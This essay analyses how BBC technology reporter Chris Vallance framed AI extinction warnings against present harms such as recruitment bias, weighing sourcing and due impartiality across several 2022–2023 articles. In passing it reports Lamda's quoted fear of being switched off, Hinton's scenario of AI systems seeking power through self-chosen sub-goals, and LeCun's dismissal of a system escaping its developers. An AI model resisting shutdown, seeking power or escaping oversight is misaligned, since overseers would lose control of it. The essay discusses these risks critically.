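# How Chris Vallance's BBC journalism frames existential and near-term AI risk

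## Chris Vallance, the BBC's rules and the articles examined

Chris Vallance is a technology reporter at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster. In the spring of 2023, some AI developers began to warn publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, and Vallance wrote several of the BBC News articles that brought those warnings to a mass audience. The same articles quoted researchers who thought the warnings were overblown and wanted more attention paid to the damage AI was already doing. Vallance had to decide whom to quote, in what order and at what length, on a question that experts could not settle.

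Vallance worked earlier in radio, and in 2008 was on the team of iPM, a Radio 4 programme that grew out of the station's news programme PM and drew many of its stories from listeners and bloggers. *Web 2.0* (2008), a set of notes on a talk Vallance gave that year, describes two examples. A listener's tip about police access to communications data became a story that the Information Commissioner commented on and newspapers then picked up. A map on which people could describe how the credit crunch affected them drew 22,000 participants, though the strongest story came from an email about the price of heating oil. Vallance argued for this method on the grounds that mainstream news outlets all follow the same agenda and that many people with expert knowledge never listen to the programme.

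Vallance was reporting on technology for BBC News by June 2022 and has since presented the BBC World Service technology programme *Tech Life*. A BBC episode listing from the time of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, credits Vallance as presenter and includes an item on whether the AI boom is adding to electronic waste.

Chris Vallance is a different person from Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser and later science minister, and now chairs a British AI taskforce, as Saran (2026) reported in July in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*.

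### The terms of the argument

Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, such as people surviving but losing all control over their future for good. Vallance covered a one-sentence statement about this risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

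Near-term harms are those AI already causes or soon will, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A reporter can interview someone refused a loan by a biased system, and an auditor can test the system. Human extinction has not happened, so the evidence about existential risk consists of argument, extrapolation from current systems and the judgement of specialists. A news story about this risk therefore depends heavily on who is speaking.

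Many of the gravest warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody had built AGI in 2023, but headlines seldom have room to distinguish it from existing systems, so they use "AI" for both AGI and a flawed recruitment tool.

Framing is the selection, order and wording by which a report suggests what an issue is about and what matters in it. Vallance described a good example in his 2008 talk. iPM had interviewed Clive Sinclair, the home-computer pioneer whose C5 electric tricycle had been a famous flop. Sinclair talked about computing and the internet, and mentioned in passing his long fascination with flying cars. Newspapers focused on the flying cars, while the blog Boing Boing posted the whole interview and highlighted the computing. The same interview produced two quite different stories without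 any need for false quotation.

### What the BBC asks of its reporters

The BBC requires its journalism to show due impartiality. Its *Guidance* begins with the simpler requirement to reflect all sides of an argument and favour none. The word "due" is harder to apply. The BBC defines due impartiality as impartiality "adequate and appropriate to the output", taking account of the subject, the nature of the content, what the audience is likely to expect and any signposting that shapes that expectation. For news it adds a duty of due weight, which applies to events, opinion and the main strands of an argument. A reporter therefore has to identify the main positions, work out how much support each has and allot space accordingly.

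Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5*, which sets the regulator's rules for news on British television and radio, explicitly states that due impartiality does not require dividing time equally or airing every argument. The BBC describes its own guidelines as more demanding than Ofcom's.

The BBC's rules have changed since Vallance wrote the articles. The current rules on impartiality, the BBC's *Impartiality*, are Section 2 of a new edition of the Editorial Guidelines. The BBC's *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* (2025) dates its publication to 24 June 2025, and it took effect that September. The articles on AI risk fell under the previous edition, BBC (2019), where impartiality was Section 4 and came after accuracy. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* noted both the reversed order and a wider scope. The 2019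 guidance on impartiality dealt largely with politics and public policy, whereas the new edition covers "controversial issues" of many kinds, including any subject that attracts a high level of public and political debate.

AI extinction plainly qualifies under the new wording. In early 2023 an editor could have argued that it was a science story, at least until the prime minister began to answer questions about it. That distinction has limited importance, because the 2019 edition already required due impartiality in all news, and it is fair to hold the articles to that standard. Ofcom's broadcasting code covered programmes but not website text. Ofcom has since drawn up a separate *BBC Online Material Code*, with a section on due impartiality and due accuracy, following a December 2025 update to the agreement between the government and the BBC.

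Due weight is hard to apply to existential risk from AI because there was no broad scientific consensus for reporters to follow. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% to 10% for human extinction from AI, depending on how the question was put, but only 17% of those invited replied. Even if the figure is roughly right, one editor could conclude that most experts think extinction unlikely and give the warnings a modest place, while another could conclude that a 5% chance of everyone dying should lead the bulletin. The BBC's definition does not settle whether weight should depend on the number of experts on a side, their standing, or the size of what is at stake. Giving the two camps equal room can also create false balance if the evidence is lopsided.

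The current guidelines also have a section on contributors' affiliations, which is relevant because many of the people quoted on AI risk run or work for AI companies. Another section, "Scrutiny, Campaigns and Consensus", is relevant because the two best-known warnings of 2023 were campaigns, with organisers, signatories and an interest in coverage.

### The articles and their limits

Six articles from 2022 and 2023 are the basis for what can be claimed about Vallance's framing.

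| Date | Headline | Byline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *Google engineer says Lamda AI system may have its own feelings* | Chris Vallance | A claim that a chatbot is sentient |
| March 2023 | *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* | Chris Vallance | The pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* | Zoe Kleinman and Chris Vallance | Hinton's resignation |
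| May 2023 | *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* | Chris Vallance | The extinction statement |
| June 2023 | *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* | Chris Vallance | An interview with Marc Warner, a member of the government's AI Council |
| June 2023 | *Meta scientist Yann LeCun says AI won't destroy jobs forever* | Chris Vallance | LeCun's dismissal of the extinction warnings |

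Copies of BBC articles often circulate without bylines, so attributing them takes some care. An Indonesian version of the Lamda article directly supports that byline, since it names Vallance and gives the job title "technology reporter". For the 2023 articles, this report follows the bylines other works usually give. Those works usually credit the Hinton article jointly to Vallance and Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, so its choices cannot be attributed to Vallance alone. Fewer works cite the Warner and LeCun reports, so those two attributions are less secure.

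An article may also include work by people its byline doesn't name. Editors often write the headlines, and they may cut, reorder or add to the text. Articles can also change after publication. News Sniffer's record of *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*, the article on the pause letter, lists five changes, with the second version appearing about two hours after the first.

The sample is also small and concentrated in time. Five of the six articles appeared within three months of each other, when prominent people were issuing warnings faster than ever before. A reporter assigned to cover an open letter about catastrophe will write an article that begins with catastrophe. The six articles can show how Vallance treats such a warning once it is the day's news, but not how much of Vallance's work on AI concerns extinction or how Vallance would report on the far more capable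 systems of 2026. The later *Tech Life* item on electronic waste concerns a present-day harm, but a presenter's credit is weak evidence of who chose the subject.

### A startling claim: the Lamda article

The earliest of the six articles is about sentience, the capacity to feel, rather than existential risk. The two are separate, since a machine could be sentient or dangerous without being both. But they pose much the same problem for a reporter. A person with inside knowledge makes an extraordinary claim about an AI system, most specialists reject it, and the reporter has to explain the claim and the objections to readers who have never used the system.

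Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI division, had come to think that Lamda, a Google program for free-flowing conversation, might be sentient. Lamda was short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Lemoine published a transcript of a conversation with it as evidence. He was on paid leave by the time BBC News published *Google engineer says Lamda AI system may have its own feelings*, about five months before ChatGPT was released.

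The headline attributes Lemoine's claim to an engineer and qualifies it with "may". The opening sentence repeats the claim and adds that Lemoine wants people to respect the system's "wants". Google's denial comes in the fourth sentence, followed immediately by company spokesperson Brian Gabriel's statement that there was no evidence of sentience "(and lots of evidence against it)". Someone who read only the first few lines would therefore have seen both the claim and Google's denial.

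The transcript comes next and is the most vivid part of the article. It includes several of Lamda's answers, among them one that calls the system a person and one that describes a deep fear of being turned off. Vallance compares the second to Hal, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. The article uses the verbs of an ordinary interview, such as "says" and "replies", for Lamda. It switches to the more distant "the Google computer system" only after the most dramatic line, in which Lamda likens being switched off to death.

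The outside experts come after the transcript, under the subheading "Its master's voice". Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University likens Lemoine to the dog that heard a gramophone and thought its master was inside. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, says people are known to see minds in machines on the slightest cues, and that Google's engineers are no exception. She gives the example of Eliza, an early chatbot. Vallance briefly explains that popular versions of Eliza turned a user's statements into questions, as a therapist might, and that some people found it good company. This is probably the most useful passage in the article for a newcomer, because it offers a reason why an intelligent person could be sincere about Lamda and still be wrong.

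The article does well on due weight. No independent expert in it supports Lemoine, which fairly reflected opinion at the time, and the sceptics include people with no tie to Google. However, the sourcing is thinner than it looks. Both professors' remarks come from Twitter, not interviews, and the article omits that Brynjolfsson is an economist. It mentions that philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over whether a computer could be sentient but quotes none of them, so readers learn that experts reject the claim but not what would count as evidence for it.

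The article's best technical explanation comes near the end, from Gabriel, speaking for Google. He says that such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences, and that Lamda tends to go along with leading questions. If asked what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur, for example, it will produce text about melting and roaring. The first question the article quotes from Lemoine is strongly leading, because it assumes that Lamda would like more people at Google to know it is sentient and then asks whether that is true. The article prints this question near the top but does not connect it to Gabriel's explanation.

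Near the end of the article, Vallance reports that some ethicists took the episode as proof that companies should tell users when they are talking to a machine. This near-term concern applies whether or not Lemoine was right.

The article ends with Lemoine's hope that others who read Lamda's words "will hear the same thing I heard". Giving the last word to the person everyone else has just contradicted can look like a concession to the better story, but it can also be fairness to someone outnumbered and on leave from work. The quotation just before it complicates both readings, because in it Lemoine says that he listened to Lamda "rather than thinking in scientific terms". Some readers, having already read about Mitchell and Eliza, will have taken that as a confession.

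## How the articles weigh extinction warnings against present harms

In 2022, Blake Lemoine was almost alone in his alarm about AI. Nine months later, well-known professors and company founders were alarmed too, so a reporter could no longer present the debate as one engineer against everyone else.

### The pause letter

The headline of the March 2023 article, *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*, makes the request sound broader than it was. The halt would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The article mentions "fears of a threat to humanity" in its first sentence and explains in its third that the halt would last six months and apply only above a certain capacity.

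The signatories signed because they thought companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They also warned of two near-term harms, a flood of misinformation and the loss of jobs to automation. Vallance adds that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had recently reported that AI would probably raise productivity but could automate millions of jobs. Other experts told the BBC that the effect on employment was very hard to predict.

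Under the subheading "Outsmarted and obsolete", Vallance next reports the letter's question about whether to develop non-human minds that might eventually "replace us", introducing it with the words "More speculatively". The article follows the letter's order, in which misinformation and jobs come before replacement. But Vallance or an editor added the adverb, which implies that this danger rests on weaker evidence than the other two. That judgement was reasonable in March 2023, when chatbots were already producing false statements and nobody had built a system that could replace humanity, but at first nobody quoted in the article had made it.

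News Sniffer, a website that saves successive versions of news stories, labels its two earliest saved texts of the article versions 1 and 2. Neither includes an outside critic of the letter. The only difference is a question in version 2 about whether the world is ready for "the coming AI storm", apparently a link to other BBC coverage. The site seems to number versions from 0, as it does for The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023), so an earlier version probably existed.

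About 20 hours after version 2, News Sniffer recorded a third version with four new paragraphs. Three give the views of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the letter and defends it. He says more about near-term harms than about catastrophe. He begins with weaponised disinformation, people losing work to machines, and students who plagiarise or lose motivation. He then says that advanced AI may in future threaten human control over civilisation, and calls sensible precautions "a small price to pay".

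The fourth new paragraph quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, who accuses the signatories of concentrating on "speculative, futuristic risk" and ignoring "the version of the problem that is already harming people". This could puzzle readers who have just read that the letter covers misinformation and jobs. Narayanan's wording suggests that a single problem can have a speculative version and a current one, and that the signatories chose the wrong one. An example would have helped, such as the difference between a future flood of machine-made propaganda and a person today acting on a chatbot's wrong answer, which both come under misinformation.

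The additions made the article much fairer, but they came late for a story that probably drew many of its readers on the first day. The delay may have had practical causes. Russell spoke to BBC News directly, and Berkeley is eight hours behind London. Narayanan's criticism came from something published online, possibly after version 2 appeared. Still, for most of a day, the phrase "More speculatively" was almost the only sign in the article that anyone might doubt the larger warning.

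The article comes closest to explaining that warning when it quotes a passage from an OpenAI blog post, which the letter also quoted. OpenAI wrote that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI", meaning one far cleverer than people and pursuing aims its makers did not intend, could do grievous harm to the world, and so could an autocratic government with a decisive lead in the technology. Vallance quotes the passage without separating these dangers, though they call for different remedies. Better engineering might prevent the first but would not prevent the second, because the system would be working as its owners want.

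The article closes by reporting that the signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies did not agree to one quickly, and wanted new authorities to regulate AI. The final sentence adds that the UK had ruled out a dedicated AI regulator.

### The extinction statement

Two months later the warning was shorter and much starker. The headline of the BBC News article, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, qualifies the claim with "could" but doesn't qualify "experts". Adding "some" would have told readers that experts disagreed. People usually warn about dangers they believe are real, so "warn" makes a claim sound more credible than "says", the verb in the Lamda headline. An editor may have chosen both words.

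The article opens with the warning and names OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads had endorsed it. It then quotes the statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The fourth sentence reads, "But others say the fears are overblown." Google's denial came at the same point in the Lamda article, but this article does not name the objectors or give their reasons until much further down.

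Before those reasons, the article lists four possible disasters from the Center for AI Safety's website:

- Someone could turn AI into a weapon, for example by using drug-discovery tools to design chemical weapons.
- AI-generated misinformation could destabilise society and damage its ability to make decisions together.
- Power over AI could collect in fewer and fewer hands, allowing regimes to impose narrow values through surveillance and censorship.
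- People could become dependent on AI and lose the ability to manage without it, as in the film *Wall-E*.

None of the article's four scenarios explains how humanity would die out. Chemical weapons could kill a great many people, but the other three scenarios describe societies that are badly damaged or badly run. A permanent tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe in the wider sense of the term, but the article doesn't explain that sense, so a reader expecting extinction scenarios may wonder why misinformation is on the list. The article also omits the misaligned system from OpenAI's blog post, which the BBC had quoted in March, although that system is more relevant to the headline than the *Wall-E* scenario.

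Misinformation and concentrated power were also present concerns in 2023, and both come up again when Vallance turns to the critics. He writes that many other experts consider fears of AI wiping out humanity unrealistic, and a distraction from problems such as bias in existing systems. These are separate claims, since a researcher could think extinction quite possible and still believe that discussing it takes attention from people whom AI is harming today, or think it very unlikely and see no harm in the discussion.

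The article quotes Narayanan, who had told the BBC earlier that current AI is "nowhere near capable enough" for the feared disasters to happen, and that talk of them has drawn attention away from near-term harms. The first claim doesn't fully answer the signatories, who were worried mainly about systems that did not yet exist. How reassuring it was depended on how quickly AI would improve, which the article doesn't discuss. Someone could check the second claim by measuring whether coverage of bias fell as coverage of extinction rose, but the article offers no evidence either way.

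Elizabeth Renieris, a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes the fullest argument in the article. She expects AI to lead to more automated decisions that are biased or unfair, and that the people affected can neither understand nor contest. She also expects much more misinformation, which would erode public trust, and greater inequality, especially for those with poor access to technology. Many AI tools learn from text, art and music that people made, and Renieris says the tools' creators have in effect moved wealth and power from the public to "a small handful of private entities".

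Most of Renieris's warnings are also predictions. She says that advances in AI "will magnify" unfair decisions and drive the spread of misinformation. Only her point about ownership describes something she thinks has already happened. The article accurately says she worried more about risks "closer to the present", which suggests that the dispute was partly over how far ahead to look and how much evidence to ask for. Renieris was extending a visible trend, since biased decisions and misinformation already existed, while the signatories were predicting an event with no precedent.

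Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, replies that people should not set present concerns against future risks, because work on some of today's problems can help with many later ones. The overlap between the lists supports him. Better ways to trace AI-generated falsehoods would help with both Renieris's concerns and the fear that misinformation will destabilise society. His case is weaker for other problems, because rules that let a rejected applicant challenge an automated decision would do little to stop someone designing a chemical weapon. Hendrycks also does not address Narayanan's complaint that public attention is limited, which means that even compatible causes can compete for ministers' time.

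Those who fear extinction get the headline and the opening, but none of them explains in the article why AI might cause it. Hendrycks discusses only how the two concerns fit together. Renieris, who is more worried about near-term harms, gets more space than any signatory. Readers who stopped after three sentences would have seen only the warning and missed the better argument for attending to near-term harms, which appears by the middle of the article.

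Soon afterwards, Vallance's own wording leans towards the critics. Recounting the history of the debate, he writes that coverage of "the supposed 'existential' threat from AI has snowballed" since the pause letter. The quotation marks around "existential" may only reflect the BBC's habit of marking other people's terms. But "supposed" implies that the threat may not be real, without attributing that doubt to anyone. "Possible" would have been neutral. The phrase almost reverses the headline, which presents the danger as something experts warn about and leaves out their opponents. The headline gave the stronger signal, and readers saw it first and in larger type. Different people may have written the two, or Vallance may have been trying to correct for the headline.

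The article ends with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who stresses AI's benefits, including help for paralysed people and the discovery of antibiotics. Sunak says people will be concerned by reports of existential risk and that he wants them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". He doesn't mention bias or who owns the technology, so the government's reply addresses the signatories' concern but not Renieris's.

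### The Warner interview

The BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* is built around an interview with Marc Warner, who had signed the extinction statement. Warner ran Faculty AI, a company that helped customers use OpenAI's products, and sat on the AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government. He thought that some artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems might eventually have to be banned. The headline leaves out the important word "general", but the article's first sentence makes clear that he was talking about AGI.

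Warner distinguishes AGI from "narrow AI", which does a specific job such as translating text or looking for cancer in medical images. He thinks governments can regulate narrow AI much as they regulate existing technology. He argues that AGI is different because humans dominate the planet primarily through their intelligence. If companies build something at least as intelligent as people, he says, nobody can give "a good scientific justification of why that should be safe". Warner concedes that disaster isn't certain, but he thinks the risk calls for caution.

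At the very least, Warner wants strong limits on compute, the processing power developers put into these systems. He also wants transparency and audit requirements and more safety technology built into the systems. He sees a strong argument that society may at some point decide "enough is enough" and ban algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of compute. He thinks governments, not technology companies, should make that decision.

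The argument puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that AGI is safe. Regulators already treat new medicines in roughly this way, but a sceptic would attack this step first, and the article includes no sceptics. The article also does not examine the compute limit. Such a limit is attractive to a regulator because compute is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it would work only while more capable systems needed more compute. If developers learned to get the same ability from less processing power, they could pass the danger point without reaching the limit.

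The article gives the case for near-term harms one sentence, reporting that "some say" concern about AGI distracts from problems with existing technology, such as bias in recruitment or facial-recognition tools. It doesn't identify who says this. In the next sentence, Warner responds that the objection is like asking whether people want cars or aeroplanes to be safe, and says "I want both".

The comparison with aeroplanes and cars is apt but only partly answers the critics. Making aeroplanes safer does not make cars more dangerous, and a country can regulate both. But cars and aeroplanes have separate regulators, with their own staff and long records of accidents to learn from. In June 2023 Britain had no dedicated AI regulator, and ministers were just deciding which risks to worry about. The critics argued that ministers would focus on the more dramatic danger. Narayanan or Renieris, both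 of whom the BBC had quoted only days before, could have made this argument.

The article treats a second objection the same way. "Others say" that too much regulation might put off investors and stifle innovation. Warner replies that safety could give the UK a competitive advantage, because people need AI to be safe before they can get value from it, just as they need an aeroplane's engines to work. An interview naturally gives most of its space to the person interviewed, and Vallance did include the objections, but the critics are unnamed and don't get to answer Warner.

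The remaining paragraphs cover politics and add to the sense of urgency. Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, says new laws will take two or three years to come into effect while the technology accelerates "beyond belief". She and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, want voluntary rules in the meantime. The subheading above this part is "Too late", in quotation marks, though nobody in the article uses those words.

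### One article or a whole output

Taken alone, the Warner article is lopsided, but about two weeks later Vallance (2023) devoted a story, *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun says AI won't Destroy Jobs forever*, to an opponent of the extinction warnings. LeCun called some experts' fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He agreed that computers would become more intelligent than people, but thought this was many years away, and said that developers would not build a system they realised was unsafe. The article mentions the government adviser's recent comments to the BBC, so the two stories can be read as an exchange.

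Warner worries that nobody can show in advance that AGI will be safe, whereas LeCun assumes that developers will recognise an unsafe system in time to leave it unbuilt. LeCun's answer is strong if the danger is apparent early, but it fails if a system can look safe until it is running. A reader would have needed both articles to see this disagreement, because neither compares the two men's arguments.

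Ofcom's code lets broadcasters achieve due impartiality on controversial matters over a series of linked programmes, provided these deal with related issues within an appropriate period and reach a similar audience. The same reasoning applies to web articles, because fitting every view into every story would make them dull and sometimes absurd. But people who watch a series know there is another episode, whereas many readers reach a web article through a search or a friend's link and never see the next one. They are also unlikely to choose articles by byline. A fair test would probably require any article about a disputed warning to say who disputes it and why, and the wider output to give the other subjects their own stories.

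The article on LeCun only partly addresses nearer-term harms. LeCun responds to the fear of extinction and also says that AI will not permanently destroy jobs, so he is reassuring about both the distant danger and a nearer one. Someone who read the Warner and LeCun stories together would get a fair idea of the dispute over AGI but learn little about the people whom existing systems treat unfairly.

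Vallance's October 2022 article *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias* covers a Cambridge University study of software that companies use to choose job applicants. Kerry Mackereth, one of the researchers, said that such tools cannot strip out race and gender and leave only the qualities relevant to a job, because ideas of what makes a good employee are already bound up with race and gender. Her colleague Eleanor Drage compared software that judges personality from video to phrenology, the discredited theory that skull shape reveals character.

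The researchers and six computer-science students also built a simplified tool that rated photographs of candidates for five personality traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. The scores changed when someone altered a picture's brightness, contrast or colour saturation, which have nothing to do with personality. This cannot show that every commercial product has the same fault, but the article cites other evidence. A German public broadcaster had found that glasses or a headscarf changed a candidate's score in a video, and Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool that discriminated against women.

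Vallance also presents the other side, citing Hayfa Mohdzaini of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a professional body for human resources. She says that AI can increase diversity by filtering a larger pool of candidates, though it can also miss good ones if its rules and training data are poor. Her organisation's research suggested that only 8% of employers used AI to select candidates. The Cambridge study cited a 2020 international survey in which nearly a quarter of 500 human-resources professionals reported using AI in recruitment. The surveys covered different people and used somewhat different questions, and Vallance reports both figures without trying to reconcile them.

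This story gives evidence of a kind that the articles on existential risk lack: a reader can follow what the researchers did and see why the result is a problem. It also names two people who could have made the objection that the Warner interview leaves anonymous, whose first example was bias in AI recruitment tools. Vallance had spoken to them eight months before that interview. The recruitment story had no need to mention extinction, and doesn't, but articles about extinction do need to mention near-term harms because critics complain that extinction warnings crowd them out.

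The duty of impartiality falls on the BBC and not on each reporter separately, so whether extinction warnings and present harms each got due attention is a question about the whole newsroom. *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News* (Lao and You, 2024) accordingly examines the BBC's coverage rather than one journalist's work. A limited search found no separate bylined stories by Vallance on AI misinformation, fraud or regulation beyond the Warner interview, and no bylined article on AI risk from 2024 to 2026, though he may well have written some. The latest story found was the LeCun article of June 2023.

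## Who is quoted, and what the label "godfathers of AI" does

Four of the five articles from 2023 report a warning about advanced AI. The table below sorts people named in those four articles into two groups: those identified as making or signing a warning, even an earlier one, and those identified as doubting the danger or putting near-term harms first. It leaves out politicians, company statements and people mentioned without a view. The last column lists people who gave the BBC a new comment for the story, so tweets, blog posts and older interviews do not count. All entries come from the final version of each article, which matters most for the pause-letter article because it was revised so much.

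| Article | Warn about advanced AI | Doubt the danger or stress near-term harms | Quoted directly | New comment to the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell | Arvind Narayanan | Russell, Narayanan | Russell |
| Hinton's resignation, May (joint byline) | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Matt Clifford, Musk | None | Hinton, Bengio, Clifford | Hinton, Clifford |
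| Extinction statement, May | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Dan Hendrycks, Musk | Yann LeCun, Narayanan, Elizabeth Renieris | Hendrycks, LeCun, Narayanan, Renieris | Hendrycks, Renieris |
| Warner interview, June | Marc Warner | None | Warner | Warner |

Eleven people warn about AI's risks and three doubt the warnings. Of the eleven, Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Warner ran companies, while Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The other four are Wozniak, who co-founded Apple; Russell, a professor; Hendrycks, the head of a non-profit; and Clifford, who chaired a British government research agency. Clifford is the hardest to classify, because he also spoke of AI's "enormous upside". All three doubters held university posts. The warnings came mostly from company heads and prize-winners and the doubts from academics, though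 LeCun, one of the doubters, had also shared the Turing Award and worked for Meta.

The company heads mostly just signed the warnings. None of the four articles quotes Musk, Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, so readers learned that the people building the most powerful systems feared them but not why they kept building them. The people who argue for the warnings are less famous, apart from Hinton and Bengio.

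Five of those who warned gave the BBC new comments, but only one doubter, Renieris, did. This affects the quality of the argument as well as its balance. Narayanan's remarks in the extinction-statement article came from an earlier conversation with the BBC, which may be why they do not fully answer the signatories.

That article quotes the doubters at much greater length. BBC News quoted 126 of their words and 21 of Hendrycks's. Adding the quoted passages from the statement, the Center for AI Safety's website, the pause letter and an OpenAI blog post brings the other side to 94. Renieris alone has 86 words, more than any other expert, although the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, has 104. But the pause-letter article quotes 50 words from Russell and 14 from Narayanan, and the other two articles quote no doubters.

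### The Hinton article

The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* is the only one of the four without a critic, named or unnamed. Vallance shares the byline with Zoe Kleinman, so the article's choices may be either reporter's or an editor's. Hinton announced his resignation in a statement to the New York Times, then gave the BBC an interview. A BBC video page quotes him as saying he could "now just speak freely" about the dangers.

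Hinton's most informative remarks are about how digital systems learn. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Developers can run many copies with the same weights, let each learn from different material and then share the results among all the copies. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. The comparison helps explain how a chatbot could know more than any person, but not why such a system would be dangerous.

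The article relies on what Hinton called "a kind of worst-case scenario". When the BBC asked what he meant by "bad actors", he imagined someone like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, and the robots eventually arriving at "I need to get more power". A sub-goal is a step towards a larger aim, such as finding a taxi in order to catch a flight. Power helps with almost any aim, so a system that chose its own steps might seek it without being asked. The article leaves out this reasoning. The mention of Putin also obscures it, because readers could conclude that the danger starts with a malicious ruler, when a well-meaning company could make the same mistake.

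Hinton was less alarmed in the interview than the headline might suggest. He thought AI would bring many more benefits than risks "in the shorter term" and did not want development to stop. He also thought a pause would be difficult, because China would get a big lead if the United States stopped. Just before this, the article quotes Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, saying "we need to take a step back". The two men disagree about the remedy, but neither doubts the danger, and the article mentions LeCun only as the third winner of their prize.

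Two passages in the BBC's own voice make the story more dramatic. One describes the chatbots of 2023 as "the rise of AGI" and explains AGI as AI that "can be trained to do a number of things within a remit". That definition is far weaker than the usual one, which ChatGPT did not meet. A month later, the BBC quoted Warner defining AGI as systems meant to match or beat humans at "essentially, every task". Readers who remembered the earlier definition might have thought the possible ban Warner was discussing would cover ChatGPT.

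The other passage ends the article with the claim, stressed with "make no mistake", that "we are on a speeding train", and the concern that the train will one day start "building its own tracks". Only the second part is presented as a concern, while the first states as fact that AI is moving dangerously fast and taking everyone with it, which was roughly what the pause letter's supporters and critics were arguing about. Both passages are in closing commentary that resembles the analysis BBC editors often add to news stories, so Kleinman, the technology editor, may have written them.

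A critic of Hinton was easy to find. In an Associated Press report that Fortune published on 3 May 2023, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, listed discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography among the harms people were already suffering, and said that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". (She is not the Melanie Mitchell of the Lamda article.) She was also upset that he had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after the company pushed out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models. Google then forced Mitchell out too.

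Mitchell's criticism bears on Hinton's remark to the BBC that Google had been "very responsible". It does not show that he was wrong about the future, since someone can neglect a present problem and still foresee a later one. The only other comment on Google's conduct in the BBC article comes from the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who agreed with Hinton. The Associated Press probably had a little more time, but the BBC could have used one sentence about Gebru to tell readers that people inside Google had been warning about language models for years.

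### The sceptic leads

Vallance's June article reverses the arrangement by giving the headline to LeCun, who called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", and framing the debate in his terms. It presents the other side by mentioning Warner's interview.

*Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune, describes LeCun making the same case that week at a Meta press event in Paris. He specifically rejected the scenario in which developers accidentally build a superintelligent system that escapes before they realise what has happened. He argued that people would not give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are closed environments where a program can do no outside harm. He agreed that existing language models were unsafe but said people were wrong to extrapolate from them because they were "also not the future".

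He compared discussing the safety of superintelligent AI to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet built. The idea might have sounded frightening, yet careful engineering eventually made jets extremely reliable. The analogy is a fair answer to anyone who treats the current lack of a safety method as proof that nobody will ever find one. It is a weaker answer to Warner, who had asked for caution until somebody could show that AGI was safe. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study an AI failure that caused human extinction.

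Kahn names Hinton and Bengio as LeCun's opponents but quotes neither of them in reply. So journalists outside the BBC also let one eminent person speak almost unopposed, including in stories that don't favour alarm.

### Where the label came from

Reporters could present Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as natural opponents partly because the press had already grouped them. By 2016, Canadian media were calling Hinton the "godfather" of deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, which uses neural networks with many layers. The use of the label for all three men seems to have spread with the 2018 Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced in March 2019.

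ACM (2019) headed its Turing Award announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". The citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, praises breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". On the day of the announcement, BGR's *The 'godfathers of AI' just won this year's Turing Award* (2019) and Bloomberg News' *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019) broadened the label from deep learning to AI. This was a large change, because deep learning is only one approach to AI, and researchers had been working on AI for decades before deep learning succeeded.

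The BBC's extinction-statement article introduces the three men together, puts "godfathers of AI" in quotation marks and explains that they earned the name through groundbreaking work, for which they also won the prize. The BBC's Hinton article opens by calling him "a man widely seen as the godfather" of AI and mentions the shared prize only much later.

### The case for the label

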